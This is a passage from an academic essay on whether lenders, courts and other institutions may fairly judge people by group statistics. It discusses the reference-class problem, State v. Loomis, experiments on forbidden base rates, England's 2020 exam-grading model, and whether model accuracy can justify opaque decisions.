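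Her demand for a guarantee is much harder to apply to loans. Nothing guarantees that the applicant will default, and by the lender's own estimate, the applicant probably won't. If lenders needed a guarantee, they could never refuse anyone for being too risky. Refusing a loan also doesn't declare that someone did something wrong, as a guilty verdict does. The demand suits decisions that work like accusations, such as stopping a benefit because a model has flagged the claimant for fraud.

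Schmalbeck (1986), in *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence*, replied to Thomson in the same journal issue. He would rather make Red Cab pay than leave an injured driver with the cost, and he thinks the unease arises instead because nobody can be confident in the 60%. Red Cab's drivers might be more careful than their rivals, or work in another part of town. He compares a buyer who may reject a shipment of light bulbs if more than 4% are faulty. Finding three bad bulbs among the first 50 and finding 60 among 1,000 chosen at random both give an estimate of 6%, but only the larger sample is a sound basis for rejecting the shipment.

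The lender's sample of 100 has the same weakness. If the true risk among borrowers like the applicant were exactly 15%, about one in ten groups of 100 would still contain 20 or more defaulters by chance. The lender's 20% figure is a rough estimate, but she presented it as a fact in her letters. More records would reduce this problem but not Thomson's worry.

### Acting unlike the others

A more direct objection is that the applicant can choose to behave differently from people like her. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, make this point about university admissions. A student may do better than similar students before her, so a university that treats its prediction as certain holds her responsible for their results. *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) discusses groups that algorithms create, whose shared features may have no intuitive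 link to the outcome. It argues for judging people on their actual history while accepting that they can change.

The usual reply is that a probability leaves room for choice. As Beeghly observes, someone who expects a woman to pick up a baby at a party, because women often like babies, need not think that she has no choice. Similarly, the lender's estimate of a 20% chance of default allows that the applicant may repay. But the lender's decision does not reflect that uncertainty. If 100 people like her apply, the lender refuses them all, including the 80 or so who would have repaid. None of them gets a chance to prove the lender wrong, and the lender only records repayments on loans it has granted, so it cannot learn from its data that they would have repaid. The objection has less force where default is not a choice, as when a borrower falls ill or loses her job.

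Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, take the objection further than Lippert-Rasmussen or Eidelson by asking whose data a prediction uses. One can estimate a coin's bias by tossing that coin 1,000 times or by tossing 1,000 similar coins once each. The choice hardly matters for coins, but they think it matters morally for people. An insurer could base a driver's premium on her own driving record or on the accidents of other people of her age and sex. The second method makes her pay for strangers' accidents. Some participants in the laboratory study by Binns and colleagues likewise accepted predictions based on a person's own past but not on other people's.

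Viganò and colleagues conclude that predicting from other people's data is wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. Many things can, such as a doctor's need to save a life in an emergency. Anyone may also use group statistics when information about the individual is too costly or impossible to get. Loans often fall under that exception, because few applicants have taken out enough similar loans for their own record to yield a probability. Even an insurer that uses a driver's personal record may need group data. If the record shows two crashes in ten years, the insurer would probably have to look at other drivers to know how well those crashes predict the next year.

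### Schauer's defence of generalising

That difficulty is close to the central argument of the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, a well-known defender of judging by generalisation. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, explains it with an employer who turns away smokers because they are less productive on average. When smokers complain, the employer instead tests each applicant's productivity. The test is a better generalisation than the rule about smokers, but the employer still has to generalise from scores to performance at work. Unless the test is perfect, some people who do badly on it would have done the job well.

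The same applies to interviews, references and the impressions of an experienced loan officer, who judges new customers by the ones she remembers. Schauer doubts that a right to be treated as an individual is plausible. He thinks the sensible questions are how many people a generalisation misjudges, how badly this harms them, and what resources a more precise one would require.

More precise statistics can reduce the number of people wrongly refused. If the lender knew only people's occupations, it would refuse every hotel and restaurant worker, because 17% of them defaulted and its limit is 15%. Out of 100 such applicants, it would turn away 83 who would have repaid. Now suppose it could use information about debts and past payments to divide them into 60 people with a 10% risk and 40 with a 27.5% risk. It would lend to the 60 and refuse the 40, of whom 29 would have repaid. The number of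 people wrongly refused would fall from 83 to 29, and the lender would make money too. If statistics were banned, the loan officer would have to rely on her memories to judge all 100.

Greater precision helped these applicants because the lender would otherwise have refused them all. It hurt the group in the previous section, whom the lender would otherwise have accepted. Who is harmed by the remaining mistakes therefore depends on where the limit lies.

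Schauer's argument also leaves open whether all accurate generalisations are equally acceptable. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes that evidence is tainted if it is informative only because of unjust social conditions. DNA and fingerprints are not tainted in this sense, but a criminal record might be if people reoffend because injustice continues to expose them to the same pressures. By the same reasoning, even if the lender's figure for hotel workers is accurate, it would be tainted if the workers defaulted more often because their employers illegally withheld wages.

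### One applicant, two true risks

Suppose a second lender uses the same records but ignores occupation. It looks for past borrowers who, like the applicant, have lived at one address for six years, have always paid their rent on time and save a little every month. It finds 100 of them, of whom 8 defaulted, so it puts her risk at 8% and offers her the loan. Both lenders have counted correctly and she belongs to both groups, so true statistics can support either decision.

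A person belongs to countless groups, each with its own rate, and the rates do not show which one applies to her. This is the reference-class problem, which John Venn raised in the nineteenth century and Hans Reichenbach later named. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, cites an influential argument by Alan Hájek that the problem affects every theory of probability meant to guide decisions. Building a better model would therefore not remove it.

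Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. The obvious choice here is the borrowers who belong to both groups of 100. Suppose there are only five of them, and one defaulted. That 20% rate matches the first lender's figure, but it would have been 0% with one fewer default and 40% with one more. With so few people, the result is consistent with an underlying risk anywhere from about 1% to about 70%. The rates for the two larger groups, 20% and 8%, don't help either, because they are compatible with all five having defaulted or none.

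The lenders could instead test whose method predicts better across all their customers. That would give a business good reason to prefer one method, but the method that predicts better on average may still predict worse for this applicant.

Many computer scientists and philosophers have hoped that calibration would make scores mean the same thing for everyone. A score is calibrated if, for example, 20% of people given a 20% risk of default do default. It is calibrated within groups if this also holds separately for, say, men and women. Hinsch defends a closely related standard, by which a computational procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across demographic groups.

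Hu objects that the applicant is a hotel worker and a tenant as well as a woman, and that a score can be calibrated for women but badly wrong for tenants. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group, because any set of people counts as a group, including the 20 defaulters among the first lender's hundred. Each of those 20 had a score of 20%, but all of them defaulted.

Nobody could identify that group in advance, so it would be unfair to blame the lender for missing it. But the example shows that a lender cannot justify a refusal just because its statistic is true. It has to defend its choice of group, for example by arguing that debts are more relevant to repayment than rent. That argument is a justification in the sense of the previous section, and the applicant can dispute it.

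### Whether more features help

Modern models can use hundreds of features, so their makers might say that the models no longer judge people by groups. This reply answers some versions of the objection better than others. More features bring a lender closer to Lippert-Rasmussen's standard of using all the relevant information, and also to Eidelson's if some of them reflect the applicant's choices. They do little to meet the objection of Viganò and colleagues, because the model still learns from other people's loans. Cen and Raghavan, who favour individualised rules, concede that these rules still hold a person responsible for what others did, though the others become "increasingly similar" to her.

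Narrower groups also leave fewer past cases to base a prediction on. Cen and Raghavan describe a medical model that predicts a patient's outcome from similar past patients. If its designers add the patient's height and weight in every year of life, the matches become closer but far fewer, as happened with the five borrowers. More complicated models avoid empty groups by assuming that similar people have similar risks, and they use that assumption to estimate the risk for someone with no close match.

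Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data. For example, nothing known today can settle whether the applicant will lose her job next year. Cen and Raghavan therefore propose a right to be an exception. A decision-maker should not presume that a rule fits the person in front of it, and the more harm a decision could do, the surer it must be that she is not one of the people the rule gets wrong. She would not have to prove a mistake, which is often impossible. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail, for instance, can never show that he would have turned up for trial. As an extreme case, they imagine deciding at birth whether to lock someone up for life as a future murderer, a decision that no amount of information about the baby could justify.

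By this standard, a lender needs only modest certainty to refuse one £5,000 loan, and its 100 records might be enough. The harm grows if most lenders use the same model, because they would all misjudge the same person. Someone misjudged by a bank manager could have applied to a rival bank, where the manager made different mistakes.

### State v. Loomis

The law has long treated criminal sentences as decisions that need individual attention. Cen and Raghavan cite *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), in which the US Supreme Court held that defendants facing the death penalty were entitled to an individualised decision. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether using a risk score was compatible with individualised sentencing in a non-capital case.

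Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a defendant with data on others. The judge mentioned the risk assessment when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that the scores violated his right to an individualised sentence because they described groups. He also objected that the company kept its method secret and that the program took his sex into account.

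The court agreed that COMPAS describes groups, and that a sentence determined by its scores might be unlawful for that reason. But it let judges consider the scores alongside other evidence, for example when choosing conditions of supervision or identifying low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing scores must also carry written warnings that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual, that its method is secret, that no validation study has been done for Wisconsin, and that research suggests it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk. The court reasoned that including gender improved accuracy, much as Schauer would have.

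The compromise resembles Lippert-Rasmussen's standard, with the score as one item in a full file, but how a judge should follow it is less clear. The court allowed judges to use scores when considering whether an offender could live safely in the community, provided the scores did not determine the answer. But a judge who decides that an offender can't live there safely will usually send him to prison. The warning about groups is true, but judges can't learn from it how much less weight to give a score. Loomis's sentence stood because the trial judge had given other reasons for it and said that it would have been the same without COMPAS.

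## Whether people reject group statistics even when they are accurate

Eric Loomis could object that his COMPAS scores described groups without having to show that the scores were wrong. The £5,000 applicant could likewise accept the lender's arithmetic and still object to the refusal. If most people think as they do, a lender could not win them over by making its model more accurate. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on whether people think this way, but the results are easy to misread because people who dislike a statistical judgement often think it inaccurate too. An experiment tests this directly only if it compares a group-based judgement with an equally accurate alternative and participants believe the two are equally accurate.

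### Two kinds of 80% evidence

The psychologist Gary Wells came close to meeting both conditions in 1992. His mock jurors read about a colour-blind woman suing the Blue Bus Company because a bus killed her dog. Only Blue Bus and Grey Bus used the road, and she could not tell which company's bus it was. Some jurors read statistical evidence against Blue Bus, and others read a witness's evidence. Both kinds made it 80% likely that the bus was blue.

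Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, repeated the experiment with 152 psychology students and gives the wording of the case. In the statistical version, an investigator compares tyre prints from the dog with each company's ten buses. The prints match eight blue buses and two grey ones, which makes the Blue Bus company 80% likely to be responsible. In the witness version, an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes away logged a blue bus ten minutes before the accident. His past entries were right 80% of the time for buses of either colour, which also makes Blue Bus 80% likely to be responsible if the two companies use the road equally.

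Almost all the jurors who read the statistics put the probability well above the civil threshold of more probable than not, but few found Blue Bus liable. Jurors who read the attendant's evidence gave a similar probability but were far more likely to find against the company. The statistics and the attendant's account were equally accurate, so this is direct evidence that people can believe a statistic and still refuse to act on it.

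Thomson's explanation for such unease, the missing causal link, does not fully explain the tyre case. The accident itself produced the tyre prints, although not the mix of tyres in each fleet, and most jurors still would not rely on the prints. Wells suggested instead that evidence sways jurors only if their view of the facts would affect their view of the evidence. A juror who decides that a grey bus killed the dog has to conclude that the attendant made a mistake, but she does not have to doubt the tyre comparison, which is correct whichever bus it was.

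Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, replicated the effect but, by Tripp's account, showed that this theory was wrong. They also tested whether jurors simply prefer to rely on another person, by having a computer program conclude that Blue Bus was liable. Jurors accepted the program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's. The best-supported explanation was that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine that the defendant is innocent, though measures of what jurors imagined explained only part of their verdicts.

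If that idea is right, the wording of a refusal could matter a lot. On reading that 20 of 100 similar borrowers defaulted, the £5,000 applicant could easily picture herself among the other 80. That would be harder if the lender wrote only that its system had classified her as high-risk, even though the classification came from the same 100 records. She might accept the classification more readily, but she would know less about how the lender reached it.

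The jurors were deciding who had done wrong in the past, whereas a lender refusing a loan is not. The group was also a fleet of buses, so nobody could feel stereotyped. The jurors also may not have been following the law. Allen and Smiciklas argue that American law has no general aversion to statistical proof, and that reliable statistics can support a verdict even if they have no particular connection to the case.

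### Forbidden base rates

A base rate is how common something is in a group. In 2000, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and four colleagues published experiments on "forbidden base rates", statistics that people think it is wrong to use even if they are true.

In one experiment, 199 undergraduates read about an insurance executive who must decide whether to sell home insurance in six towns. Fire or break-ins damage 10% of the houses each year in three of the towns and less than 1% in the other three. Some students read nothing about race, while others read that 85% of the people in the high-risk towns were Black and 85% of those in the low-risk towns were White. The researchers later added a version in which the high-risk towns were 85% White. The risk figures were the same in every version, so any difference in the answers came from the racial information and not from the accuracy of the statistics.

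Students rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, whether the executive should charge everybody the same price. Among those with liberal views on race, the average was 4.8 when nobody mentioned race, 4.5 when the high-risk towns were mostly White, and 6.6 when those towns were mostly Black. Students with moderate or conservative views gave lower ratings than the liberals in that last version, and the conservatives did not become more willing to charge high prices when the people paying them were Black.

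The liberals agreed more strongly than the others that the company should not use the statistics whether or not they were true, and that charging different prices would be wrong even if it made more money. They were no more likely to doubt the figures or to claim that equal prices would be more profitable in the long run. So they rejected the base rate on moral grounds rather than by disputing its accuracy. This is the clearest experimental evidence that people can find group-based reasoning illegitimate however accurate it is, but the finding applied to one racial pattern and mainly to students with one set of political views.

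In another experiment, 330 people played insurance agents in Columbus, Ohio. To make a fair profit, the company had to charge $100 a year in low-risk neighbourhoods, $200 in medium-risk ones and $1,000 in high-risk ones, or a flat $430 everywhere. Participants chose a price for a homeowner in the high-risk area. Some were then told that 70% of the people there were Black, compared with 10% in the low-risk area, and were allowed to change their price. Of the 52 liberals in this group, 27 lowered it, as did 9 of the 40 moderates and 2 of the 48 conservatives. Eleven people in the group, nine of them conservatives, raised it.

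The fire risk had not changed between the two prices. The participants had learned a fact about who would pay, which made the price they had just set unacceptable to about half the liberals. The other half kept their price or, in one case, raised it, so even among liberals, who objected most, a link with race did not always lead people to reject the statistic.

The students were also more outraged by an executive who refused to sell policies in the high-risk towns (an average of 32.0 on an index from 7 to 63) than by one who sold everywhere at one price (17.7). These averages combine the versions with and without race. The £5,000 lender also refuses people instead of charging them more, so it might meet more hostility than an insurer that uses similar statistics to set prices.

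### Doctors, nurses and butchers

Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018), in *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, studied a milder inference about gender. A man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Suppose that the man has a 70% chance of being the doctor, because most doctors are men, and that doctors are four times as likely as nurses to have performed surgery. (Nurses perform some minor operations.) By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, the man has a 90% chance of being the doctor if he has performed surgery, and the woman has a 63% chance if she has. Their chances would be equal only if nurses never performed surgery.

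When Cao and colleagues told 199 people that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, 93% said that both were equally likely to be doctors. Participants then read that someone else thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated the fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence of this statement at an average of 2.28 on scales from 1 to 7. In a further study, people could share 30 cents with the person who had made the judgement. They gave an average of 4 cents if that person had judged the man more likely to be a doctor, and 10 cents if the person had judged the two equally likely.

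Cao and colleagues asked another 896 people for their own estimates of the chance that the man or the woman was the doctor, before and after learning one fact about one of them. The table shows the averages for participants who learned that the person had performed surgery. The last row shows the estimates implied by Bayes' rule, given each participant's own assumptions about doctors and nurses.

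| Estimated chance of being the doctor | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Before any other information | 68.7% | 29.6% |
| After learning that the person performed surgery | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| What Bayes' rule implied after that news | 87.7% | 72.2% |

Participants therefore used gender much as a statistician would, though they gave the woman a somewhat higher probability than their own assumptions implied. In the last study, 348 people first made a similar estimate about a pilot and later rated someone who had made the judgement about surgeons. Even those who gave that person the worst possible ratings had estimated that a man was about ten percentage points more likely than a woman to be the pilot.

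Participants condemned the more accurate of the two judgements, but they rated its accuracy at only 2.31, about as low as its fairness. Most of these studies therefore show people rejecting a statistical inference that they thought was mistaken. The study of pilots comes closer to supporting the claim, because participants condemned a kind of reasoning that they had just used, although they may not have noticed the similarity.

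Participants reacted differently to other occupations. When the man and woman had carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete, at least a third of participants agreed that the man was more likely to be a butcher, firefighter or construction worker. Participants' ratings of someone who said so averaged roughly 3.5 to 4, close to neutral. The gender mix of each job cannot fully explain the difference, since it is about the same for butchers as for doctors. Cao and colleagues suggest that the status of the job matters, or that people support gender equality more strongly in professions such as medicine.

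They also suggest that participants were judging the speaker. Someone who says that a male surgeon is more likely to be a doctor may be a careful statistician or a sexist, and listeners may reasonably think that sexists are more common. A company that uses gender or race in a model could attract the same suspicion. Truthfully explaining how the model used these traits would confirm that they counted, but it would not prove that the company's motives were good.

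### An explanation that reveals race

The participants who lowered their insurance prices did so after learning something true, and a truthful explanation of an AI decision can have the same effect. *Explaining Models* (2019), by Jonathan Dodge and colleagues, reports a study in which about 160 online workers judged the fairness of a model's predictions about whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The model was built on records of people whom the COMPAS program had scored, and the explanations given to the workers used the four styles that Binns and colleagues had set out.

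Some explanation styles made the model seem less fair, and the case-based style again did poorly. Other styles increased people's confidence in it. Counterfactual explanations were better at revealing that a defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been another race, while explanations of the whole model gave a better view of its general fairness. People's reactions also depended on their views about algorithms and on what they thought made a decision fair.

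Dodge and colleagues did not compare the model with an equally accurate method that ignored group membership, so their study cannot show whether people would reject accurate group statistics. But it suggests that acceptance depends partly on which true facts an explanation highlights. The £5,000 applicant might object less after the counterfactual letter, which left out her occupation, than after the input-influence letter, which listed it.

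### Algorithms that seem to miss the context

Google's engineers rejected a proposal from its staff analysts to use algorithms in hiring and promotion, even though the company could show that the algorithms were as accurate as the existing process and more efficient. In *When eliminating bias isn't fair* (2020), Newman, Fast and Harmon argued that people react this way because they expect an algorithm to reduce them to numbers and therefore to miss how the facts about them fit together.

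In their first experiment, 199 working adults read that either managers or an algorithm had chosen half of a company's workforce to be promoted or laid off. Participants rated the managers' decisions at 4.92 out of 7 for fairness and the algorithm's at 4.21. They assumed the algorithm had considered more factors (7.5 on average, against 6.0) but had paid less attention to qualities such as leadership and attitude. Adding more factors to a model might therefore do little to make it seem fair unless people think they are the right factors.

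In a larger experiment, 1,654 employees of a private university read about a possible new way to decide promotions, pay and layoffs. Either a human resources team or an algorithm would make the decisions, based either on figures such as hours worked and project completion or on leadership, attitudes and potential for growth. Ratings were low throughout. The choice of criteria mattered at least as much as whether a machine applied them. Replacing the team with the algorithm lowered perceived fairness by 0.17 points, and replacing the personal qualities with the figures lowered it by 0.28.

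In the last experiment, 213 students prepared for a video interview that they thought could lead to job opportunities. Some learned exactly what the evaluator would look for, including insightful ideas, facial expressions and tone of voice. This made the process seem fairer when human professionals were to judge the videos, but not when an algorithm was. Newman and colleagues conclude that people doubt that an algorithm can put such information in context even if it has it. This finding weakens the view that explanations can make people see a decision as fair, though the students learned only about the criteria and never received a result or reasons for one.

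In their first experiment, Newman and colleagues kept the overall outcome the same, since the company promoted or laid off half its workforce whoever decided. They did not keep accuracy equal, because participants thought the algorithm had worse information. This belief is central to the explanation, and people who think a process ignores relevant facts about them may call it unfair for that reason. The algorithms were also not necessarily judging anyone by a group, since a system can reduce an employee to numbers using only her own sales and working hours.

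Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered students at Boston University a free stress assessment. Some students read that a doctor would make the diagnosis and others that a computer would, but all read that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of past cases. Of the students offered a doctor, 40% signed up, compared with 26% of those offered a computer.

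The researchers traced much of this resistance to "uniqueness neglect", their term for the worry that a machine will treat a patient like the average person and overlook what is special about her. People who saw themselves as more different from others resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the machine's care was described as personalised, or when the machine only advised a doctor who made the decision.

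The stated accuracy was equal, but the students could have believed the figure and still thought it did not apply to them. A patient who considers herself unusual will not be reassured that a computer is right about 85% of patients if she thinks it gets the unusual ones wrong. This is an example of the reference-class problem, because she doubts that other people's results reveal much about her own. Her doubt is about accuracy in her own case, and a doctor who asked her a few questions might settle it.

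Uniqueness neglect also disappeared when the patient was someone else. Most studies of automated decisions ask people to judge what happens to a stranger, such as Kim in the loan study by Yurrita and colleagues. People may therefore object more to group-based reasoning when it is applied to them.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In the summer of 2020, England used group statistics to award grades that decided university places. The pandemic had forced the government to cancel A-levels, the exams that most applicants to English universities take at 18. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to give each pupil the grade that teachers thought the pupil would most likely have got, and to rank the pupils in every subject. The teachers graded generously, and more than a third of entries would have earned an A or A*, the top grades, compared with about a quarter in 2019.

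Ofqual wanted the 2020 results to be comparable with earlier ones, so it adjusted them with a statistical model. It had consulted on the principles in April and published a technical report of more than 300 pages alongside the results. According to the report, the model started with the grades a school's pupils had received in the same subject over the previous three years. It adjusted those grades if the 2020 pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. Pupils then received the resulting grades in the order their teachers had ranked them.

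Suppose a school had 25 chemistry pupils, as able as those before them, and past pupils had earned 4% A*s, 16% As and 24% Bs. The school would get one A*, four As and six Bs. The pupil whom teachers ranked second would receive an A, even if they correctly thought she deserved an A*. If nobody at the school had earned an A* in three years, the top pupil would usually have had little chance of one. In very small classes, where statistics were least reliable, teachers' grades counted, alone or combined with the model's.

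When pupils got their results on 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades were lower than teachers had proposed, and roughly 3.5% were lower by two grades or more. Protests followed immediately. On 17 August, Ofqual dropped the model, and its chair conceded that the approach had caused anguish and damaged public confidence. Pupils received their teachers' grades, or the model's if those were higher.

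Ofqual explained its method truthfully and in unusual detail, but still had to abandon it. The explanation may even have made matters worse, because pupils who read it could see that the results of people they had never met had helped to set their grades. They could not have influenced those results, and by August they could do nothing about their own. This real case comes close to a pure example of people objecting to group reasoning itself.

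But the model had other faults, and any of them could have caused protests. Many pupils lost university places because of lower grades, and people object to bad news whatever method produces it. The grades were also often inaccurate. When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 entries, it gave many pupils a different grade from the one they had earned, even though the test ranked pupils by their real exam marks, which was more accurate than any ranking teachers could have supplied.

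The method also treated schools unequally. Private schools tend to have small classes, so more of their pupils kept the generous grades their teachers had given them. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2.0 points at state comprehensives. Appeals were also confusing. Pupils could not challenge their teachers' ranking, and two days after the results Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them within hours. Scotland had already abandoned its own adjusted grades on 11 August, so English pupils knew that a government could reverse such a decision.

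Accuracy was therefore not equal, and the alternative that pupils demanded gave most of them better grades. The replacement was also not obviously more accurate, since teachers had awarded far more top grades than pupils usually earned. Pupils who had gained from the model kept the grades it gave them, which suggests that the protests were mainly about harm to particular people rather than about statistics. The episode is good evidence that an unfavourable group-based decision can lose public support within days, even when its method is published. It provides little evidence of how people would have reacted if the model had been right about nearly everyone.

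### Race, relevance and control

People accept group statistics in many settings, so the claim that they always find group-based reasoning illegitimate is wrong. The clearest case is insurance, where companies openly set prices by factors such as age and address. In Tetlock's experiment, when nobody mentioned race, liberals, moderates and conservatives all leaned slightly against charging every town the same price, with averages of 4.8, 4.5 and 4.3 on the nine-point scale. One of Binns's participants accepted young men's accident record as a reason for higher car insurance premiums. Mock jurors trusted a computer program's conclusion, and people barely objected to a statistical guess about who was a construction worker.

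Among the features that might explain the difference, a link with a disadvantaged racial group has the best evidence. When Tetlock and colleagues changed only the racial make-up of the towns, liberal students raised moral objections but did not doubt the figures any more than before. A protected trait alone did not produce the reaction, however. The same students did not mind when the high-risk towns were mostly White, and gender mattered for doctors but hardly for butchers. People seem to object when a statistic adds to a disadvantage they already consider unjust, much as *Evidence Without Injustice* would recommend. The law can go further than public feeling. Since December 2012, European Union law has barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums on new contracts, even if one sex makes more claims, so the reason that satisfied Binns's participant would no longer justify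 different premiums.

Relevance also matters, but researchers have not fully separated it from accuracy. University staff preferred decisions based on leadership to decisions based on hours worked, and participants in the online studies by Binns and colleagues who found a lender's factors appropriate also tended to find its process fair. But a factor that seems irrelevant will usually seem uninformative too. To separate the two, researchers would need a factor that people believed was predictive but still considered irrelevant, like occupation in the case of the £5,000 lender. The Wells experiments come closest, since jurors believed the tyre statistics but refused to rely on them, though these experiments concern evidence of past wrongdoing rather than forecasts.

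The evidence that control matters is weaker. Some of Binns's participants cared whether a person could have acted differently, and the exam pupils resented being judged by their predecessors' results. But none of these experiments varied how much control people had while keeping accuracy fixed. Tetlock's students tolerated higher prices for residents of high-risk towns, even though those residents could do little about their neighbours' fires and burglaries.

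None of these studies compares group evidence with individual evidence, at equal accuracy, in decisions an AI system makes about someone. Wells and Tetlock held accuracy equal, but they studied juries and insurance executives. Longoni and colleagues described a computer and a doctor as equally accurate, but both could have been relying on what they knew from other patients, so the study compared a machine with a person, not group evidence with individual evidence.

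A suitable experiment would tell people that a model had refused them a loan, and vary whether it had used their own repayment history or other borrowers'. Participants in both cases would see the same tested error rate, both on average and for people like them, and the researchers would check that they believed it. The researchers could then vary the trait the model used, or whether the applicant could have changed it. Without such an experiment, nobody can say how much resistance to AI decisions would remain if people believed the decisions were accurate.

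The existing evidence suggests that the £5,000 applicant's objection to the use of her occupation would get a mixed reception. Occupation is not a protected trait in most countries, and she could in principle change jobs, but the lender cannot explain why hotel workers default more often. Many people would probably accept the factor reluctantly if they believed the figures. They might react quite differently if they learned that most of the hotel workers the lender refuses belong to an ethnic minority, even though her estimated risk would be the same.

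## Whether accuracy can make up for a weak procedure

The £5,000 applicant complained about an outdated record, a late payment that looked worse than it was and a factor nobody can explain. One reply is that these faults matter only if they make the lender wrong more often. Suppose her lender writes detailed letters and hears appeals, but refuses 200 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid. A rival sends one-line refusals and hears no appeals, but refuses only 100 of them and lends to no more defaulters. The 100 extra people who get a loan from the rival would find it hard to accept that the first lender treats applicants better.

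### The case for putting accuracy first

Several philosophers defend this reply for AI systems whose workings nobody can follow. Buijsman (2026) argues against them in *Accuracy is not all you need!* and traces their reasoning to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice. A criminal trial should convict the guilty and free the innocent, but no procedure always does so. On this account, a trial procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough, and a verdict is justified, even if wrong, because the court followed that procedure consistently. Impartial judges and defence lawyers are justified because they make right verdicts more likely. By the same reasoning, refusing the applicant a loan could be justified even if she would have repaid it.

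Durán and Jongsma apply similar reasoning to medicine and call it "computational reliabilism". A doctor may trust a chemotherapy dose that an AI system recommends if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can explain the dose. Their standard of reliability requires more than a good test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail that standard even if it tested well, because experts know that the shape of a face is a poor guide to crime. London adds that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain would leave some patients undiagnosed.

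*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) uses the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. People trust the clinical trials and the regulators behind it, and they would stop if they thought the regulators had no interest in protecting patients. That condition makes the comparison with loans weaker, because a drug trial tests whether the drug helps the people who take it, whereas a lender tests whether its model predicts the lender's own losses.

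Krishnan argues that even discrimination does not call for explanations, since anyone with access to a system's results can compare them across groups. Some lawyers also doubt that explanations are worth pursuing. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which information gives people the illusion of a remedy, and asked whether a right to better decisions might serve them better. They wanted more attention for impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that a decision was unjustified, but they think such cases are too rare to support a general right.

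Some members of the public partly agree that accuracy can make up for a weak procedure. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), which draws on workshops with 60 people in four countries, lists prior verification of the system's accuracy as one reason an explanation may be unnecessary. But one American participant said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal."

Babic and colleagues do not think accuracy is sufficient either. They want a model to be both reliable and justifiable, meaning that someone can give an acceptable ethical defence of how it distributes benefits and harms. They imagine a simple, effective and fully transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs that uses all the right factors but also cuts red sports car drivers' chances by a tenth. Knowing how it works would make people trust it less, so they conclude that understanding does not guarantee trust. But the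 example also counts against relying on accuracy. Few patients drive red sports cars, so the flaw would barely change the algorithm's overall results, and people would find it only because they could see the rule.

### Accurate models in inaccurate processes

In the main reply, Buijsman accepts for the sake of argument that only results matter. In high-stakes settings, a model usually advises a person instead of deciding alone. That person may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, so the model's accuracy is weak evidence of how often the final decision is right.

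In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI system that was right 86% of the time, and could then change their minds. Each correct answer earned them extra money. They were right 53.9% of the time, slightly less often than a control group without the system (55.5%) and far less often than if they had always copied the system's answer. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

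Dell'Acqua studied 181 professional recruiters who each assessed 44 job candidates with the help of an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75% accurate, so an employer that bought the more accurate system would have ended up with less accurate assessments. Recruiters with the more accurate system spent less time on each candidate and clicked on less of the material, apparently because they trusted the system to do the work.

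It can also be hard to say what counts as accurate, because that depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) studied a risk score that judges received when deciding what to do with arrested people before trial. The decisions of the judge in the study were better than the ones recommended alongside the score, unless a negative outcome, such as a new crime, counts as much worse than needless harshness. The judge already treated men more harshly than women, and receiving the score seems to have widened that gap, an effect that measuring the score's own accuracy would not have revealed.

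Explanations might help staff who misuse an accurate model to use it properly, but the evidence for this is thin. Buijsman cites several studies in which lists of factor weights or counterfactuals did little to improve people's decisions. Explanations designed to make a particular answer easy to check did reduce blind reliance. In a study by Spatola, people who had received only answers from a chatbot kept relying on it after its accuracy dropped, and explanations seemed to reduce that risk.

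Buijsman also argues that an institution that hears objections can find out where its decisions go wrong, so its later decisions should improve. But people need to know the reasoning behind a decision to object to it. A model's test score when an institution starts using it does not measure how well mistakes will be found and corrected later.

These arguments are about what usually happens, and Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results overall, they give no reason to prefer a worse one that people can explain. They also apply less to the £5,000 lender, which refuses people automatically and has no employee to misread the score. But the lender's process can still be less accurate than its model. Testing the model on carefully checked records would not show how often the lender feeds it outdated debts like hers.

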